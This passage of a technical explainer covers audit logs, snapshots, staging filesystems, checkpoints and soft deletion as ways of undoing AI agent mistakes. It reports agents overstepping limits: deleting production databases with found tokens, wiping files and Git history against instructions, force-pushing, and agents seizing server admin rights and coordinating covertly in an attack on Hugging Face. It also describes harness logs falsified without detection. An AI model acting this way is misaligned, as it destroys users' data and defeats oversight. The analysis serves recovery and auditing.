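Suppose someone later changes entry 1 to "succeeded", which has the code 450. Its digest should now be 450, but the log still has 412. If the forger corrects that digest, entry 2 needs the digest 455 instead of 189, and entry 3 then needs 056 instead of 194. Once the forger has replaced all three digests, the chain verifies again, and only someone who had kept 194 elsewhere could tell that the log had changed. Removing entry 3 is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still verify without any new calculation.

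The toy function has only a thousand possible digests, so a forger could quickly find a false entry whose digest matches the original's. Nobody is known to have found two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. But a forger who can rewrite the whole log doesn't need a matching digest, because anyone can compute new digests for a false chain.

A secret key makes tampering harder to hide, because nobody can compute a valid digest without it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs protected by such a key. The attempts included editing a field, deleting a middle entry, swapping entries and forging digests, and the check detected all of them. This is the mathematically expected result when the forger lacks the key. No attempt removed entries from the end of the log, and none tested a forger who had the key. A harness that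 signs its own log would have it.

The alternative is to keep the latest digest where a forger cannot change it. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls and logs each decision in a hash chain, on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. He acknowledges that someone with full access to the gateway's database could rewrite the entire chain, and that only a digest held elsewhere would reveal the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes anchoring digests in a blockchain, because outsiders who check a log that the operator controls must still trust the operator.

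### Entries that were never written

An intact hash chain shows that the entries haven't changed since they entered the log, but not that they were true or that none is missing. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to the log of a coding harness and then making the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

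Omissions can also happen without any intent to deceive. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, the unmodified SWE-agent harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in those records shows a gap.

Dai and colleagues found the gaps by keeping a separate ledger outside the harness. It logs all traffic to and from the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. A program then compares the two records, treating anything only in the ledger as an omission and anything only in the harness's record as an invention or alteration. This exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for inventions and alterations raised no false alarms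 on 84 clean records. People and models that read the records without the ledger did much worse. On another set, the model that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. A human panel flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

Few deployed harnesses seem to have anything similar. In an audit of sixteen frameworks, Dai and colleagues found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three had an append-only log, but the harness itself wrote it. Language models did the audit, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

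### What an entry needs for diagnosis

A good entry lets someone who wasn't there work out what happened and why. For the second of the 120 moves, it might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use in diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Archive agent, version 3, acting for Jon | Separates the agent from people and other programs |
| Tool call | Shell command `mv` | Identifies the operation |
| Arguments | From "report-002.pdf" to "archive", with the working folder | Shows the destination and the missing slash |
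| Observed effect | Status 0; "archive" is one 4 MB file with a new checksum | Reveals the first overwrite |
| Time | 14:02:07.310 UTC | Allows comparison with other logs |
| Authorisation | Jon's request to archive old reports | Shows what he approved, which didn't include overwriting |
| Causal parent | The model reply that requested the move | Leads back to the failed folder creation |

The causal parent is the earlier entry that led to this one. Time order alone isn't enough to identify it when several agents run at once, because the entry just before an action may belong to a different agent.

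An invented case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates why the other fields matter. A company claims that a person approves every external email from its agent. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a user's confirmation, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for that recipient and attachment. Another email is missing from the agent's log, though the mail gateway delivered it. Because people share the agent's account, nobody can tell who sent it. Zhao also criticises a draft internet standard for agent identity because its minimum log fields include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would record the 120 moves but not their destinations.

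The observed effect should come from a check of the environment. Dai and colleagues altered the output of failing tests so that the model's input and the harness's record both showed a pass. The ledger had logged the test process's exit status separately, which exposed all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. The 120 moves all returned zero, so the entry also needs to record the state of "archive".

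The agent's summary can't replace these fields, because the agent writes it from the same outputs that misled it. The summary can also mislead a later reader. When Dai and colleagues asked three models to explain runs from their records, between 31% and 59% of the passages the models cited were the agent's own statements. The models underestimated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. A harness can keep the summary, but should store it in a separate, labelled field.

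### The records in the Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigators had two main sources on the July attack. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged through a software package store, which they used as an unauthorised message board. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them to reconstruct which agents had started or joined each project.

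The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Most transcripts were missing small parts, often because a container had restarted. Some communication had also taken place on other services. METR estimates that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

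It was also unclear whether the messages were intact. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the servers that ran it. METR thinks extensive changes are unlikely but couldn't rule them out. If someone had stored a digest of the board elsewhere on 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether the messages posted by then had changed.

Hugging Face, the target of the attack, reported that it recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs on a code sandbox that the agent had used (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

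### Growth, search and secrets

The outside ledger that Dai and colleagues used must hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole record at each step and the ledger keeps every version. Snapshots can grow even faster. If an agent's memory gains 1 KB with each write, a log of a thousand writes takes up about 1 MB, but saving a full snapshot after every write takes up about 500 MB.

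Searching an append-only log may cost more than storing it. Many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents and used roughly $400,000 in API credits. The agents made mistakes, and one left a large amount of data out of an early chart. An index on actor, time and causal parent would make routine searches much cheaper, but only if the log entries include those fields.

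Logs also collect secrets. A command's arguments may include a password, and its output may include a configuration file full of access keys. A harness can mask these before it writes an entry, but not afterwards. If a secret gets through, the practical remedy is to change it. Kodathala's gateway reduces the risk by letting agents refer to credentials by name and supplying the real values only after authorising a call.

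### Erasing personal data

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging. According to Zhao, this duty starts in December 2027 for one group of uses and August 2028 for another. An organisation may therefore have to keep a log and also erase part of it. If one of the 120 rows contains a former client's name and address, removing the log entry that created that row breaks the hash chain, and write-once storage doesn't allow the removal.

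One solution is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and compute the chain from the encrypted text. Deleting a person's key then makes their data unreadable without changing the entries or their digests. Kodathala's gateway uses a single master key, so deleting it would make everyone's data unreadable. On an erasure request, the gateway instead clears the person's encrypted data and keeps the row. The chain can still be verified afterwards only if it was computed from a stored digest of the data rather than the data themselves.

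Both methods have limits. A backup may contain a copy of the key, and a search index, snapshot or exported report may contain the unencrypted data. Unencrypted fields, such as a file name, can also identify someone. A plain digest of a telephone number is weak protection because a computer can hash every possible number until one matches. Adding a random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the organisation deletes that value along with the data. Lawyers and regulators have to settle whether the law treats encrypted data as erased once the key is gone.

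Deleting the key also destroys repair information. Replay can no longer rebuild the client's row, even if the agent deleted the row by mistake and someone later has a legitimate reason to restore it. The organisation also has to set up the keys before it writes the first entry, because it can't encrypt an entry that is already in write-once storage as plain text.

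## Copy-on-write snapshots and versioned filesystems

A harness that saves before-images has to know in advance which files a tool call will change, but a shell command doesn't come with a list of them. A snapshot avoids this problem because it preserves the state of every file in an area of storage at one moment. Copying all those files for each snapshot would take too long, so most snapshot systems use copy-on-write, which writes changed data to a new place and leaves the old data where they were.

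### Old and new blocks

A filesystem divides each file into blocks, often 4 KB each, and keeps references to their locations on disk. Many filesystems overwrite a block when a program changes it, but a copy-on-write filesystem writes the new version to a free block and then updates the reference. The references are also stored in blocks, so the filesystem writes a new copy of the block holding the reference, then of the block that refers to that one, and so on up to a single root. The change takes effect when the filesystem switches to the new root.

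To take a snapshot, the filesystem keeps the old root. Here is what happens to an invented file of three blocks, A, B and C:

| Event | Live file refers to | Snapshot refers to | Blocks in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file exists | A, B, C | No snapshot yet | 3 |
| Someone takes a snapshot | A, B, C | A, B, C | 3 |
| A program changes the middle block | A, D, C | A, B, C | 4 |
| A program deletes the file | Nothing | A, B, C | 3 |
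| Someone deletes the snapshot | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |

The filesystem frees a block only when nothing refers to it, so deleting the file frees D but not A, B or C. Unlike with a hard link, editing the file in place doesn't change the saved version, because the filesystem writes the edit to a new block.

Suppose the harness takes a snapshot just before the agent begins to move the 120 reports. The reports take up 480 MB, but the snapshot writes only a few blocks of its own and copies none of their contents. The moves don't copy contents either, because they change only names. The second move would normally remove the last reference to report 1 and free its 4 MB, but the snapshot still references those blocks, so they stay in use. By the end of the loop, the filesystem is holding 476 MB that it would otherwise have freed. Report 120 adds nothing to this total because the snapshot and the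 live file share its blocks.

These old blocks are the record needed for a repair, so the harness doesn't have to write a separate one. An administrator can copy the reports out of the snapshot under their old names, whether the agent issued 120 tool calls or one shell loop. But the snapshot doesn't record which command ran, and it contains the 120 database rows only if the database keeps its files in the same area of storage.

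### Files, subtrees, layers and repositories

Elephant, a research filesystem from 1999, keeps several versions of each file. This suits a person who wants yesterday's draft of one document. Zhong and colleagues object that per-file versions don't group changes by agent session, so someone repairing a large mistake has to work out which old versions belong together.

Btrfs and ZFS take snapshots of whole subtrees that an administrator has set up for the purpose, while other systems snapshot an entire filesystem at once. Either kind of snapshot combines the changes of everyone who writes there. If a colleague edited a budget in the same subtree while the agent was moving the reports, rolling the subtree back would also remove the colleague's edits. Copying only the lost files from the snapshot avoids this, but someone must first know which files were lost. Btrfs and ZFS also have their own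 disk formats, so a team must migrate its existing data before using their snapshots.

OverlayFS, part of the Linux kernel, presents two directory trees as one. The lower tree is read-only, and all changes go to an upper tree. When a program edits a lower file, OverlayFS first copies the file to the upper tree. When a program deletes a lower file, OverlayFS hides it with a marker called a whiteout. Discarding the upper tree undoes all the edits and deletions.

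OverlayFS copies a lower file to the upper tree even when only its name changes, so the 120 moves would write 480 MB that an ordinary filesystem wouldn't. Each move would also delete the copy it replaced, leaving one 4 MB file and 120 whiteouts in the upper tree. The originals would remain in the lower tree, but the upper tree would show only the final state, not the order of the moves. A tool can preserve intermediate states by freezing the upper tree and adding a new one on top, but file lookups slow down as the stack grows.

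Git, a version control system, can also serve as a checkpoint store. It stores each file's contents as an object named after a hash of those contents, and a commit records which objects made up the project at one moment. A commit before the moves would have to read all 120 reports and store a copy of each, 480 MB in total before compression. A second commit after the moves would add very little, because Git would already have an object for every report.

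| Method | What it preserves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Per-file versions (Elephant) | Old versions of single files | Which changes belong to the same session |
| Subtree snapshots (Btrfs, ZFS) | The chosen subtrees at one moment | Other paths, changes between snapshots, and who made each change |
| Whole-filesystem snapshots | Everything on the filesystem at one moment | Other disks, changes between snapshots, and who made each change |
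| Overlay layers (OverlayFS) | The lower tree, plus the net changes in each layer | Steps within a layer, and anything outside the mounted trees |
| Git commits | The files that someone has told Git to track | Ignored files, uncommitted work, and files outside the repository |

### How YoloFS stages changes

Zhong and colleagues designed the YoloFS filesystem around agent commands and sessions. It stages the agent's changes, keeping them apart from the real data until a user commits or discards them. YoloFS sits on top of an ordinary filesystem, the base, and shows the agent a view in which the changes appear to have been made. A command-line tool starts each agent command with this view as its root directory, so even a shell script that leaves the project folder stays within the view.

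An overlay's upper tree has to mirror the directories below it, which is why renaming a file means copying it. YoloFS avoids the copy by separating contents from paths. It has three parts:

- The flat file store holds the contents of new and changed files under plain numbers, without any folder structure.
- The override tree, which the kernel keeps in memory, records what now stands behind each changed path. This can be a numbered file in the store, a location in the base, or nothing.
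- The session journal is an append-only file with a record of every change to the override tree, including what stood behind the path before.

The kernel never reads the journal after writing to it. The command-line tool replays it when a user wants to review or commit the changes.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with six system calls on a folder "a" that contains files x, y and z:

| Call | Journal record | Change to the override tree |
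|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty a/x for rewriting | a/x is now stored file 1; it was base file a/x | a/x leads to stored file 1 |
| 2. Write to a/x | None | None; the data go into stored file 1 |
| 3. Delete a/y | a/y is gone; it was base file a/y | a/y leads to nothing |
| 4. Rename a/x to a/y | Stored file 1 moved; nothing was at a/y | a/y leads to stored file 1, and a/x to nothing |
| 5. Create folder c | c is now stored item 2; nothing was there | c leads to an empty stored folder |
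| 6. Rename a to c/b | Base folder a moved; nothing was at c/b | c/b leads to base folder a, and a to nothing |

The agent now sees a folder c/b containing y and z. On disk, the base still has its folder "a" with x, y and z unchanged. The sixth call moved a whole folder without copying its files. If the user discards the session, YoloFS only has to empty the store, the journal and the override tree.

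The review lists a renamed folder, a deleted x and a modified y. That is the correct net effect, but the agent actually deleted the old y and then renamed a rewritten x to y. Someone diagnosing a mistake may need the journal to see these steps.

### Snapshots inside a YoloFS session

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every agent command by adding a marker to the journal and incrementing a generation counter. It labels each stored file with the generation in which the file was created. Suppose one command stages a configuration file in generation 0, and the next command opens it for writing in generation 1. Because the stored file is from an older generation, YoloFS creates a new one and leaves the old one unchanged. Further writes in generation 1 change the new file directly, so versions that existed only partway through a command are lost.

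Ordinary file operations use only the current override tree and don't slow down as snapshots accumulate. To return to a snapshot, the command-line tool rebuilds the tree from the journal and installs it in the kernel. The journal keeps the abandoned changes. In tests on commands with hidden side effects, agents often returned to a snapshot to undo damage themselves.

If the agent moved the 120 reports under YoloFS, the journal would gain 120 rename records and the store would gain no report contents. From the second move on, each record would show that another report was already at "archive". The review would list one renamed file and 119 deleted ones, which would be odd for a request to archive 120 reports.

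If the user committed it anyway, the command-line tool would rename report 120 in the base and delete the other 119. The file store would have no copies of the deleted reports, because YoloFS never needed to make any. Staging protects the old data only until the commit. After that, the team depends on whatever snapshots or backups the base has.

### YoloFS against Ext4, OverlayFS and BranchFS

Zhong and colleagues compared YoloFS with Ext4, OverlayFS, and BranchFS. Ext4 is a standard Linux filesystem and was also the base filesystem in these tests. BranchFS is a research filesystem for agents that runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel. The researchers read and wrote a 1 GB staged file in 4 KB requests. "Cold" means the data came from the disk, and "warm" means it was already in memory.

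| Workload | Ext4 | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential read, cold | 0.5 GB/s | 0% | +1% | −3% |
| Sequential read, warm | 2.5 GB/s | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Sequential write | 0.9 GB/s | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Random read, cold | 0.03 GB/s | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Random read, warm | 2.3 GB/s | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Random write | 0.8 GB/s | −1% | −12% | −84% |

YoloFS is within 2% of Ext4 throughout the table, about the same as the variation between runs. However, the test file was already in the staging area, so the table leaves out the copy YoloFS makes when a program first opens a base file for writing. YoloFS copies the whole file into its store, so at the table's cold read speed, a 1 GB file would take at least two seconds, even if the program then changed only one byte. This delay hardly matters for source code, but it could matter a great deal for a database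 file or disk image that the agent changes again after every snapshot.

In a longer test, the researchers set up a copy of the Linux kernel's source code, built it, then repeatedly applied a patch, rebuilt, and committed to Git. YoloFS took about as long as plain Ext4, plus 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files to the base at the end. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. BranchFS added over two minutes to a build that normally takes 20 seconds, and then a bug stopped it. In a separate test, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers was too long for the kernel to accept.

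YoloFS runs only on Linux and needs a kernel module. Committing takes longer as snapshots accumulate. Each agent has its own isolated view, but if two agents stage different changes to the same file, other software must reconcile the versions. YoloFS also covers only files, so deleting a row through a remote database server or sending an email takes effect immediately.

### DeltaBox and the memory of running programs

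Restoring files can cause trouble if a program that uses them is still running. For example, a test server may keep using settings it loaded into memory after a rollback has removed them from the disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent's commands, that saves and restores files and process memory together.

DeltaBox manages files with a modified OverlayFS that can change its stack of layers while programs have files open. A checkpoint makes the current upper layer read-only and puts an empty layer on top. A rollback switches to an earlier stack. The modified OverlayFS accepts up to 500 layers because it doesn't pass them to the kernel as mount options. The layers are stored on XFS, which lets two files share blocks until one of them changes. Changing a few bytes of a large file therefore duplicates only the affected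 4 KB blocks, whereas YoloFS copies the entire file.

To capture memory, DeltaBox makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's worker process. The two processes share memory until one of them changes something, which is copy-on-write again. To roll back, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches the layers and starts a new process from the duplicate. It also writes the memory to disk in the background, in case it has to discard the duplicate.

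Dong and colleagues measured this on software repair tasks in which the agent tries several approaches and keeps returning to earlier states. A run included about 26 checkpoints and 28 rollbacks on average. Each step changed only 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. The average times were:

| System | Checkpoint | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the folder and repeating earlier commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
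| E2B (virtual machine snapshots) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine snapshots) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

DeltaBox saves checkpoints while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so the 10.8 ms this takes doesn't delay the agent. Saving and restoring state took 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, compared with 1–2% with DeltaBox. Part of the difference comes from DeltaBox's weaker isolation. E2B and CubeSandbox restore an entire virtual machine, whereas DeltaBox keeps many attempts inside one machine with a shared operating system kernel.

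At these speeds a harness could take a checkpoint after every tool call. But Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for exploring alternatives and training models, and it doesn't keep everything a repair might need. It deletes checkpoints that the search can no longer return to, which could include the one that shows where a mistake began. It doesn't restore files outside the task's repository, and it can't undo a write to a remote database.

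### What coding agents' checkpoints leave out

The checkpoints in widely used coding agents are simpler, and their coverage varies a lot. Claude Code creates one at every user prompt and keeps the 100 most recent in a session. According to its developer, Anthropic, the saved files last about 30 days by default and include only changes Claude made with its file editing tools, not changes made by shell commands. Claude Code usually can't restore edits by subagents (helper agents to which it delegates work), or edits that people and other sessions make to files Claude hasn't edited in the current session. It also skips hard-linked files and symbolic links (names that redirect to another path).

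If Claude Code moved the 120 reports with `mv`, its checkpoints would contain none of them. The rewind menu shows the option to restore files only if Claude Code has captured a file edit since the chosen point. After a session of only shell moves, the user could use the menu to rewind the conversation but not to restore the folder.

Cline's *Checkpoints* describes how Cline, a coding agent for code editors, keeps a second Git repository beside the project's own. After every tool use, including shell commands, Cline commits the project's files there, even those the project's own repository doesn't track. In a very large project, these commits can use a lot of storage and slow the agent down, and Cline suggests turning them off for such projects. The commits also leave a small gap in coverage. If a user writes a new file after one commit and the agent's next command overwrites it, no commit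 contains the user's version.

Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing* explains that when a user approves a tool that modifies files, Google's agent first commits the project to a separate Git repository in the user's home folder and saves the conversation and the pending tool call. The feature is off by default. Kiro, another coding agent, doesn't track files outside the working folder and deletes its checkpoint repository when the session ends, so a colleague who finds the damage three weeks later would find no checkpoints. Checkpoints usually focus on files, but Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that its checkpoints also include connected databases, since Replit hosts the whole development environment. Those checkpoints would cover the 120 deleted rows.

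### The 48,218 files and their Git history

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the developer had asked for 11 sets of repairs to software that analysed stock-options data, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, which contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to another place on the disk, and these led back to the live files. A cleanup script followed them and removed 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old test copy.

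The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository. Git's index survived, but the stored objects were gone. The index lists file names with the hashes of their contents, so Git could still list thousands of files but could not restore any of them. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion also removed the folders containing Git's branch pointers and logs. The developer admitted to not having used GitHub properly, and so had no complete copy elsewhere.

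This account rests entirely on one user's post, which has since been deleted. Both articles draw on that post, and neither offers independent evidence that the files were lost. They also disagree about whether the script failed to recognise the junctions or protected them but not the folders beneath them.

Git normally keeps a repository's history in a folder named ".git" inside the project, and any program with permission to delete the project's files can usually delete that folder too. Zhong and colleagues cite another report in which Claude Code ran a recursive delete from the top of a repository instead of a subfolder, destroying the ".git" folder and at least 76 commits that existed nowhere else.

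Storing the history in another folder protects it only if the agent's mistakes don't reach that folder. Gemini CLI keeps its checkpoint repository in the home folder, so it survives a deletion inside the project. But Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6, running without a sandbox, tried to redefine the home folder as a temporary one and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. That would also have deleted any checkpoint repository stored there.

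A copy on a remote server is safer, though an agent with the user's credentials can still damage it. Git's force-push replaces the server's history with the local version. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Claude Code rewrote another contributor's branch and force-pushed it. A server that refuses forced pushes would have blocked that push.

Filesystem snapshots and YoloFS keep file history where ordinary file commands can't reach it. Deleting a file removes its name from the live tree, but the snapshot keeps its own references to the data. Some readers of the Reddit post suggested looking in Windows Shadow Copy, which takes such snapshots, though nobody has reported whether the developer had any. An agent with administrator rights can delete snapshots, so its account shouldn't have those rights. In YoloFS, the kernel blocks an agent from committing its own changes.

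### Full disks and gaps between snapshots

Snapshots that share blocks store unchanged data only once. If a team takes a snapshot every hour, the 476 MB of lost reports take up 476 MB in total, however many snapshots include them. The filesystem can free the space only after someone deletes the last snapshot that refers to the reports.

When a disk fills up, deleting files doesn't free any space if a snapshot still holds them. Zhong and colleagues collected a report of a subagent that produced an 851 GB output file. If a snapshot had captured that file, the user would have had to delete the snapshot to recover the space, and would have lost every other old version that only that snapshot held. An earlier paper, *Deciding when to forget in the Elephant file system*, is mainly about how to choose what to discard.

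Taking fewer snapshots saves less space than one might expect and leaves longer gaps. With a snapshot every midnight, the team can recover all 120 old reports, but if Mara corrected report 17 at 10 a.m. and the agent overwrote it at 2 p.m., her correction is lost. A snapshot can also come too late. One taken just after move 60 would contain report 60, under the name "archive", and reports 61 to 120 under their own names, but not the first 59 reports, which total 236 MB. A harness can avoid both problems by taking a snapshot before each command that might write.

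A snapshot can also preserve a file without its contents. In another of the collected reports, an agent copied 110 legal documents and then deleted the originals. The contents were in Apple's iCloud, and the files on the local disk were empty placeholders. A snapshot of that disk would have saved only the placeholders.

### Databases and failed disks

A snapshot may capture a running database in the middle of a change. If it captures every database file at the same instant, the files look as they would after a power failure, and a database with a write-ahead log can recover from that in the usual way.

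If the data and the log are on different disks and the log's snapshot is taken a second before the data's, the data snapshot may include an uncommitted change whose log record is missing, which the write-ahead rule is meant to prevent. Git and ordinary copying tools have a similar problem even on one disk. They read a large file over several seconds, so the beginning of the copy may be older than the end.

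DeltaBox waits until its worker has no half-written files, but it can't do this for a database server outside the sandbox. It is safer to pause the database's writes during the snapshot or use the database's own backup command.

Rolling back the database files would restore the 120 rows but discard every change other people had made since the snapshot. An administrator can instead start a second copy of the database from the snapshot and transfer only the missing rows into the live database.

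Snapshots don't protect against disk failure. A snapshot shares its unchanged blocks with the live files, so a single unreadable block can damage the live file and every snapshot that refers to it. The team therefore needs a copy on another machine. After a first full copy, ZFS and Btrfs can send only the blocks that changed between two snapshots. For the reports, the first transfer would be 480 MB, and the one on the night after the agent's mistake would be a few directory blocks. The second machine has to keep its own older snapshots, because if it holds only the latest state, that small transfer will remove the 119 reports there as well.

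## Soft deletion and retention periods

A snapshot preserves everything in an area of storage, while soft deletion preserves only deleted items. It hides a deleted item but keeps the data recoverable for a set time, called the retention period, after which a purge permanently removes it. In the running example, soft deletion could restore the 120 database rows but none of the 119 reports, which the agent overwrote rather than deleted.

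### Four forms of soft deletion

Soft deletion in a database adds a column, often named `deleted_at`, to each table. To delete a row, the application writes the current time in that column and leaves the rest of the row unchanged. Ordinary queries return only rows where the column is empty, and clearing it restores the row. The database company DoltHub (2022) says the main reason for this design is to prevent data loss.

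A desktop file manager moves a deleted file to a trash folder and records its original path. The `rm` command does neither, so an agent that deletes files from a shell normally bypasses the trash.

Cloud object stores such as Amazon S3 can keep every version of a file under its name. Deleting the file then adds a delete marker as the newest version. Anyone who asks for the file gets a "not found" error, but removing the marker makes the previous version current again.

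Hosting companies can also delay the destruction of whole resources, such as a volume (a virtual disk). Railway, which hosts applications and databases, waits 48 hours. In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab describes building the delay on Temporal, a workflow engine. Temporal stores the progress of long processes, so a pending deletion isn't lost if there is a restart during the 48 hours.

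| Form | Deleting | Restoring | Purging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database column | Write the time in `deleted_at` | Empty the column | A scheduled job removes rows with old dates |
| Trash folder | Move the file and note its path | Move the file back | Someone empties the trash, or the system removes old items |
| Versioned object storage | Add a delete marker | Remove the marker | A rule removes old versions after a set number of days |
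| Delayed destruction | Schedule the destruction | Cancel it in time | The waiting period ends |

### Report 17 from deletion to purge

Suppose the team's database uses a `deleted_at` column with a retention period of 30 days. The row for report 17 might go through the following stages:

| Day | Event | Row for report 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent deletes the 120 rows | Hidden, with all its values intact |
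| 3 | Jon can't find "Spring audit" in the list and assumes it is in the archive | Hidden |
| 21 | A colleague opens "archive" and finds one report | Hidden |
| 22 | An administrator empties `deleted_at` for the 120 rows | Visible again |
| 30 | The purge job runs | Still there; without the restore, the job would have removed it |

If the agent deleted all 120 rows in one statement, the rows can share one deletion time. The administrator can then select those rows and leave out the ones Mara deleted on purpose the week before. A second column that identifies the agent's session makes the selection safer.

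This works only if the agent deletes rows through the application. An agent with direct access to the database can send a `DELETE` command, which removes the rows immediately, regardless of the column. To keep the rows recoverable, an administrator can deny the agent's account `DELETE` permission or add a trigger, a small program inside the database that saves a copy of each row before it is deleted.

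The restored rows list 119 reports that no longer exist under any name. They show which titles to look for in old emails and on laptops, but no trash folder holds the reports, because overwriting a file doesn't count as deleting it. Soft deletion in a database doesn't protect overwritten data either. If the agent had blanked the owner field in all 120 rows instead of deleting them, `deleted_at` would have stayed empty and the owners' names would be gone.

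Versioned object storage does protect against overwriting, since each write to an existing name adds a version. A move in such a store is usually a copy followed by a deletion. If the agent had moved the 120 reports to the name "archive" there, that name would have 120 versions, and each old name would still have its report under a delete marker. The store would hold 960 MB until the purge.

### Choosing the period

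The retention period has to be longer than the total time it takes to notice a mistake, find out what happened, get permission and carry out the restore. In the example, the team took 21 days to notice and one day to do the rest, so 30 days was enough. A 48-hour period would have ended 19 days before anyone noticed.

The time to notice varies, so a team can base the period on its own past mistakes. Suppose it finds 20 mistaken deletions. People noticed 15 of them in under a day, three more in under a week, another in under 25 days and the last in under 70. If acting takes two days, the choice looks like this:

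| Retention period | Time left for noticing | Mistakes the team could have undone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 day | 15 of 20 |
| 9 days | 7 days | 18 of 20 |
| 27 days | 25 days | 19 of 20 |
| 72 days | 70 days | 20 of 20 |

Such a count leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, so it makes short periods look better than they are. The right length also depends on when people next look at the records. A 48-hour period that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends before anyone is back in the office, and records that people open only for the quarterly accounts need a retention period of more than three months.

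The storage needed is the daily volume of deletions multiplied by the retention period. If a team deletes 10 GB a day and keeps each day's deletions for 30 days, the total grows to 300 GB and then stays there, because each day's purge removes as much as the day's deletions add. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* lists its object storage at $0.015 per GB per month, so 300 GB costs $4.50 a month. Keeping the same deletions for 90 days would take 900 GB and cost $13.50 a month. Disk space attached to a running database usually costs more.

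A fixed quota can be a bigger problem than the price. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user couldn't redeploy a service because the volume they had just deleted still counted towards their limit. The reply was that users can't purge a volume before the 48-hour grace period ends.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

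According to Crane, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working on a routine task in a test environment. It found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It then found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions. The agent deleted the production volume with a single API call. The whole incident took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

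Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. Meanwhile, PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Cooper also said 30 minutes, but counted from when he and Crane connected. It isn't clear when they connected, because Crane's first post includes a reply from Cooper on X, yet Crane also complains there that Cooper had not responded publicly. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your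 database. Guardrails fix that*, said the customer was "back up with all their data".

Other reports differ on what Railway recovered. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* says Railway recovered "a more recent backup". A Decrypt article, which globalcommunityweekly reposted as *AI Agent Deletes Startup’s Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*, says Railway recovered only the three-month-old backup, leaving significant gaps. The Decrypt version seems to combine Crane's Saturday post with Cooper's later statement. Crane and Cooper were directly involved, and their accounts are consistent if the gaps existed on Saturday and Railway filled them on Sunday.

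It is less certain that Railway recovered everything. Abdelwahab said it did, but Crane is quoted as saying only that he got "our data" back. Neither said when the recovered copy was made, so it is unclear whether the last entries before the deletion survived. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups offsite, but he didn't say which set Railway restored from.

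Railway already delayed deletion by 48 hours when users deleted volumes through its dashboard, but not when they were deleted through the API call that the agent made. Eleven days earlier, another customer, antjanlaban, had reported deleting the wrong volume through the same call (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). A Railway employee answered that the call deletes a volume immediately and permanently.

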